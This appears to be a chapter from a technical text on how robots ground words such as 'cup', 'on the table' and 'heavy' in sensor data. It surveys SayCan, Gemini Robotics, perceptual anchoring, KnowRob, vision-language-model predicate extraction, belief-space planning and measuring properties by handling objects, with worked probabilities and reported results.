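Shapiro and Ismail note that the features available at the perceptuo-motor level depend on the robot's perceptual equipment. If Cassie moved to a sixth body with a black-and-white camera, it could no longer test for "blue", and its descriptions of Bill and Stu would both become "a cube". Cassie would still have separate terms for the two and could reason about them as different people. But if someone asked it to go to Bill, it might drive to whichever cube it saw first and announce that it had found Bill.

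Someone therefore has to work out which words no longer work after a robot's sensors change. In *Sensor-to-Symbol Reasoning for Embedded Intelligence*, Kortenkamp, Beeson and Cassimatis (2010) proposed that the software should do this. Most robots of the time came with a fixed set of sensors and a fixed set of objects to recognise, and adding or removing a sensor meant rewriting code. In their proposal, the robot would start by reading a list of its sensors, including software that processes sensor data, and a list of the objects it may meet, with the properties that identify them. A general reasoning program would then work out which sensors can recognise which objects.

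The model for this was automated planning. A planner reads descriptions of actions and the conditions under which each one works, then searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, so it doesn't need a separate program for every task. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted similar descriptions for sensors. A camera's entry would list its range and its need for light and a clear line of sight. A thermal sensor's entry would record that it can see through some obstacles, and a texture sensor's that it has to touch the object. The robot could use these entries to choose actions as well as form beliefs. For example, it could move close enough to touch something when only texture could settle the question.

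If the robot lost a sensor, the program would work out which objects it could still tell apart. Suppose an owner tells a robot to pick up the hot cup. With a camera and a thermal sensor, the robot can check both "hot" and "cup". If the thermal sensor breaks, it can still check "cup" but not "hot". A robot with a list of what it can still check could ask the owner which cup was hot. Without that list, it might treat the missing reading as "not hot" and conclude that no cup on the table fits the description. The same mistake would be more serious if the command were to hand a child a cup that wasn't hot, because the robot might hand over a hot one.

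Kortenkamp and colleagues set out a position and did not report a working system. Their paper ends with open questions, such as which properties of an object to store and how to avoid keeping two symbols for the same object. Even in their best example, much of the work remains outside the reasoning program. They write that a satellite could switch from looking for tanks to looking for people planting bombs with only a new list of objects, assuming the right sensing algorithms existed for both. The list can record that cups have handles, but somebody still has to write or train the software that finds a handle in a particular camera's images.

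### SayCan: what would help and what would work

A list of a robot's sensors describes what it can perceive, but not whether it can reach the cup from where it is standing. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which dealt with this by learning how likely each action was to succeed. SayCan is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good way to see what the words and the body each contribute, because it keeps them so clearly separate.

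The robot had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and it came with a list of several hundred *skills*, which are ready-made motor routines such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". A large language model gave each skill a score for usefulness, based on how probable the skill's name was as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The language model received no camera images, so on its own it could easily suggest picking up a cup in another room. A second network, the *value function*, looked at the current camera image and estimated the chance that the skill would succeed. It had learned this by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. SayCan multiplied the two numbers:

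$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = P(\text{skill is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, added the skill's name to the list of completed steps, and scored every skill again. It stopped when "done" scored highest.

Suppose someone asks for the cup on the counter while the robot is on the other side of the room. With made-up scores, the first two choices could go like this:

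| Robot's position | Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the room | Pick up the cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Across the room | Go to the counter | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Across the room | Pick up the sponge | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| At the counter | Pick up the cup | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| At the counter | Go to the counter | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| At the counter | Pick up the sponge | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.017 |

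The language model scores "pick up the cup" highest from the start, but the value function gives it a low score until the robot is close enough. At the counter, the robot could pick up the sponge just as easily, but the language model gives that action a low score because it isn't useful for the task.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent successfully. In a real kitchen, correct planning fell only slightly, to 81 percent, but successful execution fell to 60 percent. When the researchers removed the value function and let the language model choose skills alone, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67 percent, so information about the robot's body and surroundings had raised it by 17 percentage points.

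The robot did worse on some kinds of instruction than the overall figures suggest. Eleven instructions depended on its current situation, such as what it was already holding, and it planned only 64 percent of these correctly. On the fifteen longest tasks, it planned 73 percent correctly and completed 47 percent, as one would expect when each extra step is another chance to fail.

On another robot body, SayCan's language model could stay the same, but the skills and the value function would have to change because they were learned from the original robot's experience. That experience included 68,000 demonstrations that people collected over 11 months by steering a fleet of ten robots. If an engineer replaced the gripper with a five-fingered hand, the value function would still estimate how well a gripper would do. Like Cassie, SayCan had one part that could move between robots and another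 that was specific to one robot, but SayCan's robot-specific part was learned from data instead of written in code.

### One model, three pairs of hands

A *vision-language-action model* works without the list of skills. It is a neural network that takes images and an instruction, such as "Pick up the cup", and outputs robot movements as numbers for the joints. No part of it is labelled as the test for "cup" or the routine for "pick up".

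Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, is a model of this kind that controls several bodies. These include Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, and the Franka Duo, a two-armed machine with two-fingered grippers. A separate *embodied reasoning model*, a vision-language model trained to reason about physical scenes and direct robots, breaks long tasks into steps and tracks progress. In one demonstration, someone told Apollo to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

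DeepMind tested Apollo with two types of hand, the Inspire hand and the SharpaWave, which has five fingers and 22 separate directions of movement. According to GMagazine, the published success rates all come from one checkpoint (a saved version of the network), which controlled both versions of Apollo and the Franka Duo. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists many of the rates.

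| Body and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock task | 40% |
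| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Each hand had different tasks, so these results don't rank the hands. Comparisons within one body are more informative. With the same hands, Apollo's success rate was about 30 points lower for the floor than for a shelf, presumably because the legs and back have to do more. With the SharpaWave hands, it could nearly always take a bulb out but could put one in only about a third of the time. To screw in a bulb, the robot must first line up the thread by sight or feel. So the reliability of "pick up" and "screw" varies with the task even on one body, just as the reliability of "striped" varies with the object.

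The robots were also slow. The Next Web article *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that they pause over movements a person makes without thinking, and that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026, and one of its test tasks was very close to "pick up the cup". The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reports that success at taking a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29 percent with the earlier baseline model to 75 percent. Success rose from 5 to 100 percent at picking up pastries with tongs, from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 0 to 40 percent at folding trousers. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent relative to the baseline, depending on the type of task. The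 robots tested included Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and the Franka Duo, but the cup result isn't broken down by robot, so we can't tell whether fingers or grippers did better with the handle.

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz also tried the new model on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into trays in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96 percent. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial. A 96 percent success rate would mean one failure in 25 attempts, which would be a problem on a line that needs thousands of brackets. This is still far better than any rate Apollo achieved with a ziplock bag, though the bracket task was much narrower.

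### What a new body still needs

DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises control of "robots of any shape or size". If one network can control both a humanoid and a pair of arms without anyone writing code for "cup" on either, perhaps grounding is no longer specific to a robot platform.

There is evidence for this view. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the previous generation of the model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, could carry out tasks on Apollo and on a two-armed Franka that it had seen in training only on a third robot, ALOHA 2. Transfer also worked in the other direction. The model could apply a movement learned on one body to another without extra work, which neither GLAIR nor SayCan could do. A programmer had to add each new movement for Cassie, and SayCan's robot needed separate training for each new skill.

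But all three bodies were already in the training data. The model had learned how Apollo moves from other tasks, so it transferred only the task. DeepMind tested the harder case, a robot the model has never controlled, with Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot. Parada writes that this model adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is far fewer than the 68,000 demonstrations used for SayCan, though those had to teach the skills from much closer to scratch.

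Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) gives results for two robots that appeared only in this last stage of training. As the average number of hours of data per task increased, the success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on the SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on the Dexmate. The previous version ended at 6.7 and 33.3 percent on the same robots.

These figures suggest that platform-specific grounding has moved into training data rather than disappeared. With the least data, the model failed more than nine times out of ten on the SO101, although it presumably had the same general knowledge of objects as it did with the most data. It lacked experience of that robot's arms. Even with the most data, the two robots were 22 points apart. DeepMind measures the data in hours per task, so an owner may need to supply much more of it for twenty tasks than for one.

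The factory trial needed preparation too. 智东西 quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. Some of the practice for new scenes and objects doesn't require a robot. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models, builds simulated copies of real scenes from video and generates thousands of practice runs in them. This data is cheaper to produce, but it is still specific to particular bodies and places.

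Some of the work is still ordinary engineering. The model card recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, along with hardware-specific safety mechanisms. It also lists robots with many joints as a weakness of the on-device model, so the promised adaptation in a few hours doesn't yet apply to hardware like the SharpaWave hand.

The move is worthwhile for most robot builders, because showing a robot 200 examples takes less skill than writing a grasping routine, and the result works on cups the programmer never thought of. But errors are harder to diagnose. If Cassie drove to the wrong cube, an engineer could look up the pair of numbers for Bill and see whether the 13 should have been a 12. An adapted model that knocks the cup over has no such entry to check, so the usual remedy is to collect more examples and test it again.

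More data does not replace a missing sensor either. The on-device model takes in text, images and the robot's joint positions. Hot and cold coffee look alike unless the hot one is steaming, so a robot with only these inputs would often have to guess when told "Pick up the cold cup", however many examples its owner had recorded.

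## "On the table": reading relations from a camera image

A camera can usually show whether a cup of coffee is on the table, though it can't measure how hot the coffee is. Planners often need such relations before the robot can move. A typical operator for picking up a cup from a table applies only if on(cup, table) is true and the robot's hand is empty.

Testing on(cup, table) is harder than testing striped(x) because it concerns two objects. A stripe test can examine one patch of the image, but here the robot has to find both the cup and the table and then work out where one is relative to the other. A programmer can write this test as geometry, or the robot can ask a vision-language model. Both methods require the robot to know which cup the planner means.

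### Keeping track of the same cup

Suppose the planner's symbol for the owner's cup is cup-22. The camera produces a stream of images, and in each one some patch of pixels may show that cup. If someone walks between the robot and the table, the robot has to decide whether the cup it sees afterwards is still cup-22. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) first defined this problem in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*. They called it *anchoring*, the task of creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the physical object it refers to.

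Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, treat anchoring as the part of symbol grounding that concerns particular objects. In the framework they describe, the robot has predicates on one side and *percepts* on the other. A percept is a bundle of measurements that the robot assumes come from one object. Each measurable property, such as hue or width, is an *attribute*. A *grounding relation* connects the two sides by listing the attribute values that are admissible for each predicate:

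$$g \subseteq P \times \Phi \times D$$

Here $P$ is the set of predicates, $\Phi$ the set of attributes and $D$ the set of values they can take. An entry such as (red, hue, 5°) means that a patch with a hue of 5 degrees can count as red. A green patch with a hue of 120 degrees can't count as red unless an entry pairs "red" with that hue. Connell's colour bins amount to a grounding relation of this kind. Words such as "large" have no sharp boundary, so the designer has to decide where their admissible values end.

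An *anchor* is the data structure that records the link. It holds the symbol, the latest percept and the robot's best estimate of the object's properties. Coradeschi and Saffiotti identified three basic functions for working with anchors. *Have another look*, by Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, illustrates them with a robot that searches a burnt building for dangerous gas bottles. *Find* links the symbol b1 to a region of the image that matches "a tall green gas bottle". *Track* updates the bottle's position as the robot drives towards it. If something blocks the view, *reacquire* restores the link when the bottle reappears.

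An anchor can also keep facts that the robot can't currently observe. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrolled a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose, driving up to each garbage can to smell it. The smell stayed in the can's anchor while the camera kept updating the can's position. After someone removed a can, its anchor lost some "life" each time the robot failed to see the can where it expected to, and eventually the software deleted the anchor. With a cup on a table, if this decay is too slow, the robot keeps treating the cup as present after someone has taken it away, and if it is too fast, the robot forgets a cup that is only hidden behind the cereal box.

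Sometimes several objects fit a description. If the owner asks for "a cup", any cup will do. If the owner asks for "the cup with the yellow mark" and the robot sees two cups with no visible mark, a robot using Broxvall and colleagues' method plans a route to other viewpoints, since the mark may be on the far side. But if both cups have a yellow mark, looking again won't help, and the owner has to describe the cup more precisely.

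The grounding relation alone is not enough to determine whether on(cup, table) is true, because it covers only predicates about a single object. "On" depends on positions stored in two anchors. If the robot has confused two cups, it will apply even a perfect test for "on" to the wrong cup.

### Computing "on" from positions

KnowRob, a system that stores and processes knowledge for household robots, can store facts such as on(cup, table) for a planner to use. This is the simplest way to supply them, but KnowRob's *Reasoning using computables* gives two reasons against it. First, the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects, and most of them may never be needed. Twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs, and "on" could hold for any of them. Second, objects move, so if the robot picks up one of the twenty, 38 of those pairs may need checking again.

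KnowRob instead uses *computable predicates*, which it evaluates by calling external code (Tenorth, Jain and Beetz, *Knowledge Processing for Cognitive Robots*). When a query contains "on", this code works out the answer from the objects' current positions and dimensions. KnowRob stores each position once and derives the relations only on request.

The same mechanism can turn uncertain measurements into definite symbols. In one example, a robot's estimate of its own location has three peaks, each at a possible location. The predicate for its location returns the highest peak. A second predicate, well_localized, is true only if there is exactly one peak, so here it is false. A planner can act on the most likely location and also check whether it is reliable, because the full estimate remains available.

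Computing relations on request takes longer when the request is broad. A question about one cup and one table needs only one test. KnowRob's tutorial *Reasoning about objects* shows a query for misplaced food, which finds butter in a drawer and buttermilk in the oven. To answer it, KnowRob has to test every pair of objects for "inside", and the tutorial warns that this causes a delay.

The answer also depends on how the programmer defined the relation. In *directional.pl*, part of KnowRob's documentation, Beßler describes the predicate is_ontop_of(Top, Bottom) as checking whether Top is "in the area of and above" Bottom. The separate predicate is_above_of has the same description, word for word, and neither description mentions contact. By this definition, a cup is on the table even when a robot's gripper is holding it over the table or when it sits on a shelf above the table.

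The tutorial seems to contain a real case of this. When a user asks what is on top of Dishwasher37, KnowRob returns both cup1 and CounterTop205. Built-in dishwashers usually have a countertop over them, so the cup is probably standing on the countertop, and the software has counted it as being on the dishwasher as well. This is harmless if someone only wants to know roughly where the cup is. But a planner that treats "on" as "supported by" would predict that the cup would stay in place if someone removed the countertop.

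*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter definition to build the robot's first map of a room. The centre of the upper object has to lie above the supporting surface and within a set distance of it. This excludes the shelf, but any single limit will give the wrong answer for some objects. If the limit is 10 centimetres, a mug 9 centimetres tall passes when it stands on the table, with its centre 4.5 centimetres up, but it also passes when a gripper holds it 4 centimetres above the table. A vase 30 centimetres tall fails even when it stands on the table, because its centre is 15 centimetres up. Measuring from the bottom of each object would correct the error with the vase, but on a crowded table the bottom is the part that other objects are most likely to hide.

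An engineer can trace a failed geometric test to a few numbers, as with Cassie's colour and shape codes. The engineer can also reuse the definition on any robot whose software supplies three-dimensional positions and sizes, though a robot without depth measurements would need another way to estimate them.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can judge "on" directly from an image, without a definition or a map of positions. But a planner can't easily use its answers, because the model may call the same object "red", "red block" and "red square" in different sentences, and the planner would treat these as three objects.

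*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) deals with this by restricting the form of the model's answer. A person first supplies the predicates, including "on", and the types of object that each can take, whereas some robots invent their own predicates. The model then lists the objects in the image, choosing a type for each from a fixed menu and giving it a name. Next it lists the facts, filling each slot in a predicate with one of those names. This prevents it from producing facts about a table it hasn't listed, though it can still wrongly place the cup on a table it has.

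Azirar and colleagues tested three models, each with three worked examples in the prompt. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed. A perfect list scores 1. The relation scores also cover a few facts about single objects, such as whether a block has nothing on top of it.

| Scene | Model | Objects | Relations |
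|---|---|---|---|
| Real images of blocks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Mistral Small | 0.958 | 0.883 |
| Discs on pegs, 3D simulation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.998 | 0.763 |
| | Mistral Small | 0.994 | 0.841 |
| Simulated kitchens | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 0.851 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.839 | 0.695 |
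| | Mistral Small | 1.000 | 0.754 |

In the kitchens, two of the models found every object but still made many mistakes about relations. A model would score 0.85 if 20 facts were true and it listed 17 of them plus three false ones. Azirar and colleagues attribute the low kitchen scores to small objects that are hard to tell apart, and to facts that never change during a task, which a model can't easily learn from three examples. So some errors may come from misunderstanding the predicate rather than misreading the image.

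The lists were still useful for planning. With Flash Lite, the weakest model in the kitchens, a search program that started from the listed facts and tried out actions in a simulator solved 60 percent of the kitchen problems. When the same model wrote the whole plan, it solved 40 percent. In a two-dimensional world of blocks, the success rates were 95 percent with search and 40 percent without it. The search can still succeed when a listed fact is wrong but irrelevant to the goal, whereas one wrong step in a written plan usually makes the later steps fail. Azirar and colleagues had not yet run the method on a physical robot.

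A planner that needs every fact to be right is in a more difficult position. Suppose a scene has 20 predicates and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole description is correct is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So nearly two in three descriptions contain at least one error. For 95 percent of descriptions to be fully correct, each answer would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time. Better models will help, but a house contains far more than 20 relations, so it also makes sense to ask about fewer of them.

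### Five questions and a better view

Oloo and colleagues' robot checks only the facts its next action depends on. Before picking up a cup from a table, it checks that the cup is on the table and within reach, and that its own hand is empty. If each check is right 95 percent of the time, all three are right about 86 percent of the time. After picking up the cup, the robot checks that it is holding it. If a check fails, the robot corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

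For each predicate, the robot asks a vision-language model five versions of the same question, including "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup sitting on the table?", and takes the majority answer. If each answer is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

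Voting would therefore cut the error rate from 20 percent to about 6 percent if the five answers were independent, but all five questions go to the same model with the same image. If a bowl hides the bottom of the cup, rewording the question won't reveal it. Suppose the five answers are bound to be identical in half of all cases and are independent in the other half. The majority is then right about 87 percent of the time. If the answers are always identical, voting leaves accuracy at 80 percent.

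Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Five identical answers would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time if errors were independent, but about 15 percent of the time in the half-and-half case, so a robot should not treat a unanimous answer as proof.

Oloo and colleagues partly allow for this. When the five answers agree, the robot asks the model whether the current view shows enough to settle the matter. If the model says no, or if the five answers disagree, the robot asks which way to move: left, right, in front, behind, above or closer. It then moves the camera and asks everything again until the view is good enough or it reaches its limit on viewpoints. A new view can correct an error that all five answers share, which another rewording of the question usually can't. But the model that answers the questions also judges the view, so it may accept a misleading one.

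Even with a good first view, checking the three conditions for picking up a cup takes 18 questions, while a geometric test takes three quick calculations. Moving to another viewpoint takes even longer, so the number of views matters. Following the model's suggestions took fewer views than the simpler strategy of visiting fixed viewpoints around the object, which took 4.35 on average.

Oloo and colleagues tried the system on a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera on its wrist. The robot had to take a cup to another room, cut a lemon, store firmwood and move a plate from a cluttered table to a shelf, with 25 trials of each. Something unexpected, such as a dropped object or a failed grasp, happened in 72 of the 100 trials. The robot succeeded 88 percent of the time. OK-Robot, an earlier system that also used a vision-language model to deal with surprises but didn't choose new views, succeeded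 76 percent of the time. A third system, which planned tasks but not the arm's movements, succeeded 69 percent of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from the robot's hardware, not its perception.

The three systems differ in several ways, and Oloo and colleagues did not test their robot with one question instead of five, so the vote may account for little of the 12-point lead over OK-Robot. A separate experiment in simulation, where the robot didn't change its view, gives clearer evidence about when to ask. Checking facts both before and after each action led to success in 66.5 percent of trials on average, compared with 53 percent for checking only afterwards and 41.5 percent for checking only beforehand. This order makes sense because the experimenters had set half of all grasps to fail, and a robot can discover a failed grasp only by checking afterwards. The model was also more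 reliable when the robot asked a specific question, such as whether it was holding the cup, than when it asked whether the action had succeeded.

### Planning for more than one possible scene

Some questions remain unanswered even after the robot has looked around. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a planner, RoVLaP, that can act without answering them. For each predicate, it reads the probabilities that the model gives to "true", "false" and "null" (not enough evidence), rather than converting the model's answer into a plain yes or no. If null is the most likely answer, RoVLaP sets the probability $p$ that the predicate holds to 0.5. Otherwise, it ignores null and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1.

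Each new image updates the earlier estimate by multiplying the odds:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the robot starts at even odds and the model gives on(cup, table) a probability of 0.8, the odds become 4 to 1. A second image with the same result makes them 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. An answer of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged. As with voting, combining images this way overstates the evidence if both are misleading for the same reason.

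RoVLaP then combines the predicates into complete descriptions of the scene, which planners call *states*. Suppose the robot has to put the cup in a cabinet, and RoVLaP gives "the cup is on the table" a probability of 0.9 and "the cabinet is open" a probability of 0.6.

| Possible state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cup on the table, cabinet open | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Cup on the table, cabinet closed | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
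| Cup elsewhere, cabinet open | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Cup elsewhere, cabinet closed | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

The user sets a threshold, such as 0.85. RoVLaP takes the most likely states, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least the threshold, which here means the first two. It then searches for one plan that works in both. A planner that used only the most likely state would treat the cabinet as open and might push the cup into the door. RoVLaP would include a step to open the cabinet, which works in both states as long as trying to open an open cabinet does no harm.

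Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the predicates are independent, which Azran and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. RoVLaP does rule out combinations that the task description makes impossible, such as a cup that is both in the robot's hand and on the table.

RoVLaP was tested in simulated homes with GPT-4.1, an older model. The benchmark previously gave robots information about hidden objects, but this was removed for the tests. RoVLaP was compared with a planner that relied on one true-or-false answer per predicate and with GPT-4.1 choosing the actions itself.

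| Tasks | RoVLaP | One answer trusted | Model chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Medium | 57.1% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Hard | 66.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

In one task, the robot needed a bowl that was inside a closed cabinet. GPT-4.1 tried to grasp the bowl directly and failed. RoVLaP gave some probability to the bowl being hidden, so it opened the cabinet first. In another task, an object near the gripper looked as though the robot was holding it, and RoVLaP found a plan that worked whether or not it was.

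The gains are large, but the percentages for hard tasks are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from as few as nine trials. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP seems to do better because it keeps its earlier estimates when a new image contradicts them. Its first plans were valid only as often as those of the planner that trusted one answer, at 50 percent on medium tasks and 22.2 percent on hard ones. RoVLaP planned about twice per task on average, while the other planner planned four to ten times.

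Carrying uncertainty forward gets harder as the number of predicates grows. With 20 independent predicates that each have a 95 percent probability, the most likely state has a probability of only 36 percent. To cover 90 percent of the probability, RoVLaP would need a single plan that worked in 187 different states, unless it could rule some out, and such a plan may not exist. Azran and colleagues suggest asking only about predicates that matter for the task, as Oloo and colleagues' robot does.

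Another robot could use the same questions to the model, but its images would depend on the height of its camera. A robot as low as Connell's forklift would see mostly the underside of a dining table. A good model would answer that the view was insufficient and suggest moving above the table, which the forklift can't do. RoVLaP would leave on(cup, table) at 0.5 however many images the robot took from the floor.

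## "Heavy": properties a robot learns by handling things

If someone asks for the heavy box and two boxes look the same, the robot has to lift them to find out which one to bring. It can also shake an opaque bottle to tell whether it is full, squeeze an avocado to tell whether it is ripe, or knock on a pot to hear whether it is metal. *Poke and Strike* (2025) adds pushing an object to measure friction and stirring a liquid to judge how thick it is.

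Vision-language models do no better than chance at judging a property that isn't visible. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) recorded five people handling everyday objects while wearing a head camera and a pressure-sensing glove. They showed four models pairs of video clips and asked questions such as which bottle held more liquid. The models were right 66.4 percent of the time when the answer was visible, as with transparent bottles, but only 49.8 percent when it was hidden, as with opaque ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. On the hidden questions, three of the four models chose the second clip more than 70 percent of the time.

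Adding a text summary of the glove's readings, such as peak pressure and contact area, to the video raised accuracy on hidden properties to 62.9 percent. The text alone raised it to 68.7 percent, so the video seems to have interfered with the models' use of the text. After further training, one model reached 67.4 percent from video alone and 73.1 percent with the glove text added. Zeng and colleagues suspect that its video-only score relied on learned proxies, such as using the thickness of a bundle of stretched elastic bands to estimate how many there were.

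### A word as an expectation

In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) built a theory of word meaning around actions like these. His earlier systems had tied words to sensor readings from the bottom up, much as Harnad proposed, but he came to think this was only half of what grounding requires. For a robot to hold a grounded belief that a cup is on the table, the cup must have caused the belief, through light or touch. The belief must also let the robot predict the results of its actions, for example that its gripper would meet resistance if it closed at that spot. Roy argues that without predictions the robot can check for itself, an internal picture of the cup would need a further inner observer to interpret it.

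Roy uses *schema* to mean a network of beliefs linked to sensors and actions. He calls his schemas semiotic, after the study of signs, because both sensor readings and words serve in them as signs of something else. In the small schema for "soft", the robot closes its gripper and measures how strongly the object resists. It stores its belief about that measurement as a probability distribution, which serves as both a memory of past readings and a prediction of the next one. The schema for "heavy" works the same way, using the forces in the arm's joints during a lift.

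Roy's robot Ripley was an arm with seven joints, force sensors and two cameras mounted on its gripper. If someone said "hand me the heavy one" and Ripley had no weight data for the objects, it lifted each candidate and chose the one that best fitted the description. Comparing the objects avoids deciding how many grams count as heavy. A question about a single object needs a boundary that depends on the kind of thing, since a heavy feather weighs less than a light elephant. Roy suggested that the object's category could shift the boundary, but he had not built this.

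Suppose Ripley sees what looks like a full milk carton. The carton's schema predicts that the gripper will touch something at that location, get a stable grip and then need a large force to lift the carton. A large force confirms "heavy". If lifting it takes almost no force, the robot should drop "heavy" and conclude that the carton is probably empty. If the gripper touches nothing, the robot has reason to doubt that there is a carton. It may be looking at a photograph, which in Roy's scheme has the same schema as a solid object except that the robot expects touch to fail.

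This lets a robot discover its own mistakes, which a camera test for "heavy" would not do. But Roy reports no success rates, and people designed the structure of Ripley's schemas by hand. Ripley's way of finding the heavy object would also be slow on a crowded table.

### What a lift can measure

An ordinary robot arm can weigh things without a touch sensor. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, had an arm make the same 15-centimetre lift with an empty gripper and with an object in it, and recorded the torque, or turning force, at each joint. The difference between the two recordings, $\Delta\tau$, comes from the object's weight, so its mass is

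$$\hat{m} = \frac{J_z \cdot \Delta\tau}{g\,|J_z|^2}$$

Here $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared, and $J_z$ lists how much each joint's movement raises or lowers the gripper. For a half-metre arm with one joint, held level, $J_z$ is 0.5. If the object adds 1.96 newton-metres of torque, its mass is 0.4 kilograms.

On five objects weighing from 13 to 963 grams, the average error was 38 grams. That is accurate enough to tell the empty drinks can from the lightest full one, which weighed 193 grams more, but not to weigh the 13-gram object. A vision-language model given only a photograph had an average error of 152 grams. Adding the raw torques and the object's name did not significantly improve its estimates, so the model could not convert torques into grams.

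The formula works on another arm if its joints measure torque and the engineer supplies its geometry. Connell's forklift could lift a small box, but with only a camera and a rangefinder, it would have no way to weigh the box.

### Choosing between looking, lifting and shaking

Ripley weighed every candidate object. *Multi-modal Predicate Identification using Dynamically Learned Robot Controllers* (Amiri, Wei and colleagues, 2018) treats choosing which test to run as a problem to solve. A person asks whether an object fits a description such as "red, empty bottle", and the robot has to decide whether each predicate is true without wasting time.

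The decision model, a mixed observability Markov decision process, divides the situation into a part the robot can observe and a part it can't. The robot knows whether the object is on the table or in its gripper, which determines what it can do next, since it can't shake something it hasn't picked up. It doesn't know whether the object is red or whether it is empty, so it keeps a probability for every combination of answers, four for two predicates and eight for three.

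Each action carried a penalty roughly equal to the number of seconds it took. On one of the robots, the penalty was 0.5 for a look, 11.1 for a lift, and 22 for a grasp, push or press. The robot could also ask a person, for a penalty of 100. A correct final report added 500 to the robot's score, and a wrong one subtracted 500. A planning program spent five seconds searching for the strategy with the highest expected score, allowing for the chance that an action would fail.

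The program also needs a measure of how reliable each action is for each word. Amiri and colleagues estimated this from recordings of robots handling objects. Three of their results for shaking are below.

| Word | Positive result when the word is true | Positive result when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 91% | 16% |
| Beans (as contents) | 43% | 23% |
| Green | 25% | 35% |

If the robot starts at 50 percent for "heavy", a positive result from shaking raises the probability to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.16), or about 85 percent, and a negative result lowers it to about 10 percent. Shaking also gives the robot a little information about beans, because they rattle, but nothing useful about colour.

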